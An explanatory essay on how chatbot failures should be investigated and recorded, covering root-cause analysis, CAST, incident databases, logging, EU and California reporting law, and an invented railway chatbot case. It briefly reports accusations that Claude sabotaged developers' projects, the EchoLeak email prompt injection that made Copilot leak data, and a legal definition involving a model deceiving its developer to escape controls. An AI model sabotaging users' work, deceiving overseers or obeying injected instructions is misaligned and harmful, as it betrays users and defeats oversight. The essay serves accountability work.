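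A company's intentions are much harder to check. In November 2026 several developers accused Anthropic's models of sabotaging their machine-learning projects. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) describes how one developer compared two image models, one built with Claude and trained for 24,000 steps, the other built with Google's Gemini and trained for 4,000. He also said that removing Claude's changes from his code made it run 1.6 times faster. That would be good evidence that the changes slowed the code, but a model can write slow code by mistake as well as by design.

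*Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage work and attributed some of the complaints to excessive caution. But the company admitted that for two days in June it had secretly limited some AI research on another model, Claude Fable 5, and called this "a mistake". Those limits were a safeguard, not a way to save money. They show that a company can restrict a model without telling its users, so a denial needs other evidence to support it, though they don't show that Anthropic's earlier denials were false.

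An investigator with access to internal records can test such statements better than a customer can. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic had already given two contradictory explanations of several cybersecurity incidents when it agreed in September 2026 to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an inquiry into them.

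## How should chatbot incidents be recorded so that others can check the cause?

Most outsiders will never get the access to transcripts and staff that Anthropic agreed to give METR, so they can check only what a company has recorded and chosen to publish. Decades of accident investigations at hospitals, airlines and chemical plants suggest that a useful record lists several causes, assigns each remedy to someone, and includes evidence that others can test.

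### Root causes and their critics

*Root-cause analysis* is a family of methods for finding out how and why an accident happened, to help prevent another. In the "five whys", a popular version from Toyota, investigators ask why something went wrong, then why that happened, and so on about five times.

An investigator who asks why Grok praised Hitler would find that it was matching the tone of neo-Nazi posts, that an instruction told it to do so, and that a code update had restored that instruction. Another investigator could ask why the praise reached the public and find the weak filter. Both lines of questioning are reasonable, but each misses the cause that the other finds.

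*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes eight problems with how hospitals use the method, starting with its name, which implies a single cause. Investigators usually work for the hospital where the accident happened and must finish within 60 days in Britain or 45 in the United States. They may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience" and recommend something weak, such as a reminder. By various estimates, hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of the recommended actions.

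A patient at one hospital received the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the room and that the double check had failed. The hospital introduced a new protocol, training, better paperwork and a poster. A year later, a different surgeon there implanted the wrong lens in another patient. Identifying several causes evidently doesn't guarantee that a mistake won't happen again. The remedies mostly relied on people being more careful, but one repeat doesn't prove they were useless, because nobody knows how many mistakes there would have been without them.

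In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), the physician Richard Cook argued that serious accidents need several faults at once, so it is "fundamentally wrong" to attribute an accident to a root cause. *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), the Kitchen Soap post that applies this view to websites, suggests that engineers often ignore it because people who feel uncomfortable about their mistakes want the investigation to be over. If every fault was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented that accident, so a known cause is still worth fixing. But the remaining faults can combine with something else, which is a reason to keep looking after the fix.

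### Asking which controls failed

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, treats safety as a matter of control. She asks what was supposed to prevent the accident, why it didn't, and why people thought it would, rather than which part or person failed.

One of her examples is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Staff had replaced the catalyst in a reactor and were warming it up with ethylbenzene. Earlier tests had shown that the two didn't react, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. They reacted, and gas built up. An automatic system designed to keep liquid out of the exhaust also trapped the gas. The operators could not see how fast the temperature was rising, thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and added heat. The reactor exploded even though the protection devices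 worked as designed.

Other Shell plants had experienced similar incidents after the catalyst changed, but none of them exploded, because conditions there were different. So the new catalyst was not enough by itself to cause an explosion. Those incidents could also have warned the staff at Moerdijk, and Leveson asks whether Shell had failed to record them or whether the staff had never looked.

Her method for investigating accidents is called CAST. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies it to Comair flight 5191, which crashed in 2006 after taking off from a runway that was too short. The analysis lists the safety duties of the pilots, the airline, the airport and several others, along with what they did wrong, what they believed, and the circumstances in which they made their decisions. The pilots trusted a chart that construction work had made inaccurate.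 The airport relied on official notices to inform the pilots of the change, and the airline received the local notice but did not pass it on.

CAST is good at finding standing conditions, such as a missing test, that someone looking only for the trigger would overlook. But it doesn't measure how much each condition mattered, and with hindsight an investigator can nearly always think of another control that might have helped. For a chatbot failure, CAST would therefore produce a list of possible causes to test.

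### The case for naming a cause

Patient Safety Solutions' *Forget Brexit* (2016), an American reply to Peerally and colleagues, accepts most of their criticisms of root-cause analysis but still considers it probably the best learning tool a hospital has. Naming a cause can make somebody act when everyone might otherwise leave "a combination of factors" to someone else.

The reply cites a study of hospitals for US veterans in which staff never carried out 30% of the recommended actions and only partly carried out another 25%. They were more likely to carry out actions assigned to a particular person or department. This supports naming a person but doesn't require naming a single cause, since a company can list four contributing factors and put someone in charge of addressing each.

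Responsibility for investigations also mattered in controlling MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Britain required a root-cause analysis of every MRSA bloodstream infection that patients acquired through health care. *Preventing healthcare-associated MRSA bacteremia* calls this rule a cornerstone of the country's successful campaign. When one hospital adopted the same rule, the analyses were done only after its infection-control team took them over.

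Infections are common enough that a hospital can see whether they fall after a change. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of research on mental-health services, reports an argument that the method is unsuitable for rare and complex events such as suicides. Chatbots have both common and rare failures. A company can count invented references every week, but an outburst like Grok's may happen only once.

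### What incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database collects reports, which anyone can submit, of AI systems allegedly harming people, property or the environment. The OECD runs a monitor that looks for incidents in the news. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these and other efforts and finds that they define "incident" differently. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, for example, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses.

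Both rely on public information, so they contain little information about causes. The AI Incident Database has a classification of technical causes in which editors mark each label as "known" or "potential". The distinction is sensible, but none of the database's classifications covers all of its entries.

The labels can also be too broad. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the database attributes Lee Luda's offensive remarks to "distributional bias". This roughly means that the chatbot learned from skewed data, but it doesn't identify where the skew came from or why the filters missed the remarks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, similarly criticizes reports that stop at "the chatbot hallucinated". Poisoned training data, a malicious user and a bad system prompt can all lead to that description, and each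 needs a different remedy.

These incident databases include almost no chatbots that behave well, because good behavior is not an incident and rarely makes the news. As a result, nobody can use the databases to calculate how often chatbots with a particular feature fail.

Recording near misses would help, because they include faults that a tester or filter caught in time. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting them, although other high-risk fields have such systems. To calculate failure rates, somebody would also have to keep a list of chatbots in use and their main features, including chatbots that had not failed.

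### The evidence investigators need

Ezell and colleagues wrote about AI *agents*, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, but most of their advice applies to chatbots. They ask companies to keep detailed logs, records of changes, and information about tools. They also want investigators to be able to rerun an incident on the same version of the system. Each of these could answer a question that remains open in the cases above:

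| Information | A question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Logs of everything that went into and came out of the model | Did Tay repeat phrases that other users had planted? |
| Records of changes to training, instructions and code | What else did Microsoft change when it limited Bing's chats? |
| The original model, with its settings | How often does Grok praise Hitler without the three lines? |
| Results returned by search and other tools | Had Bing's chatbot been reading about Sydney before it threatened someone? |

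Some of this evidence disappears quickly. At the time of the study, Anthropic kept business customers' conversations for 30 days by default, and it had agreed to keep nothing for some approved customers. Even when records survive, they may not be enough to establish the cause. OpenAI had all of its own records when it investigated ChatGPT's flattery, but it could still only suggest how the changes had combined.

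For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues propose giving investigators access to the model on the company's premises or through a special connection. That would let outsiders repeat xAI's ablation, for instance, without the model being made public.

Reporting forms influence what investigators record. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's form includes the question "What is the likely cause?" and leaves a definitive answer to a later report. The OECD's form has a question about whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, which makes it easier to record a combination of causes. Users also need a way to report problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automatic monitors detected the rest.

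### What the law requires in December 2026

Companies don't have to report most chatbot embarrassments under the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53. The AI Act defines a *serious incident* as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
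- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report such incidents within 15 days, or sooner after a death (10 days) or a serious disruption of infrastructure (two days). But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, delayed the rules for these systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by existing product laws. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after release, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

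Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections do not include the reporting duty in Article 73, but they do contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The duty therefore probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

A general-purpose chatbot is usually not high-risk. The makers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The Omnibus also put the Commission's AI Office in charge of chatbots whose makers built the underlying model themselves, as OpenAI, Google and xAI do. The office will receive serious-incident reports about these chatbots.

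Gemini's Vikings, Galactica's space bears and Bing's insults would not meet the definition. Grok's praise of Hitler might meet it if it broke a law that protects fundamental rights. ChatGPT's flattery would qualify if it led, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health. Grok's undressed pictures of real people are perhaps the most likely to qualify, because they affected identifiable victims.

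SB 53 covers even less. Under that law, a *critical safety incident* can be harm from a catastrophic risk, or a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. It can also be a model, outside a test, deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers have 15 days to inform California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. None of the six failures fits this definition. Even the "unauthorized modification" of Grok in May 2025 doesn't qualify, because it changed the chatbot's instructions, not its weights.

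The reports that companies file need not become public. SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law and requires only an annual summary of anonymized, combined information, starting in 2027. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets in what they receive. Ezell and colleagues warn that private investigations may do little for public accountability, and suggest that authorities publish some of the data or regular reports on trends.

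### A procedure for companies and investigators

A company can keep better records without being legally required to. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a problem in one of the cases above.

1. Fix the timeline. Record when every change took effect and when the first bad answer appeared, and save the logs before routine deletion. Give the time zone, which is missing from the best public timeline of Tay's day.
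2. List every change, including changes in the users, the news and the search results. Microsoft altered Bing's models and prompts in the same weeks as it limited the length of chats.
3. Separate the trigger from the standing conditions. xAI's code update explains why Grok changed that night, but not why its filter let the posts through.
4. Name the comparators before choosing a cause. Otherwise it is easy to pick the ones that support a favorite explanation.
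5. Run the cheapest ablation first, which usually means removing an instruction.
6. State how confident you are in each cause, and publish the figures. xAI described its experiments without giving any results.
7. Revise the account publicly, and keep the earlier version available. Anthropic did this in September 2025, when it found that a fault had affected another of its models.

### The railway chatbot

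In this invented incident, a storm delays hundreds of trains on a Thursday morning, and passengers post screenshots of the railway's chatbot calling them whiners. The company first thinks of blaming angry customers, but its timeline shows that engineers installed a new model on Monday and, at noon on Wednesday, added an instruction to match the customer's tone. The chatbot had no filter on its replies, and nobody had tested it with angry messages.

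The engineers compare the incident with a storm the previous month and with the afternoon before this storm. During the earlier storm, the chatbot answered 3,000 angry passengers without insulting any of them, so angry customers alone were not enough to cause the insults. But on Wednesday afternoon it had already insulted 4 of 45 angry customers, none of whom posted a screenshot. Because the insults began before the storm, the new instruction is a more likely trigger.

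Because the old model is still available, the engineers can send 1,000 of Thursday's angry messages to four versions of the chatbot:

| | Insults without the instruction | Insults with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 6 |
| New model | 8 | 90 |

Removing the instruction would have prevented about 82 of the 90 insults, and keeping the old model would have prevented about 84. The instruction and the new model probably both contributed, and each produced few insults without the other. An ordinary filter catches 70 of the 90 insults, so the lack of a filter probably contributed too.

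At noon on Thursday, the company announces that it has removed the instruction and is still looking for the cause. A week later it publishes the instruction, the table and the test messages, without personal details. A passenger then shares an insulting reply from Tuesday, before the instruction existed. The company corrects its timeline but keeps its conclusion, because the new model had also produced a few insults without the instruction in the test.

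### What openness costs

Companies have reasons to keep some of this information secret, since competitors could learn from their training methods and attackers could learn from a detailed description of a weakness. Ezell and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers use a malicious email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed it, but the public notices left out details that would explain why Copilot followed the email's instructions. Leaving them out makes the attack harder to copy, but it also makes the fix harder for outsiders to judge. A company could publish a summary and show the full record to an independent investigator, though the public would then have to trust the investigator.

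Logs also contain private conversations. Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data.

Patient Safety Solutions reports that fear of lawsuits has made American doctors reluctant even to speak to investigators. Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using what employees tell an investigator, but people harmed by a chatbot might then find it harder to prove their case.

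Urgent repairs do not have to wait for any of this, as long as engineers save the faulty version and its logs before restoring the previous version. If they overwrite the faulty version and its logs, nobody will be able to run the ablation later.
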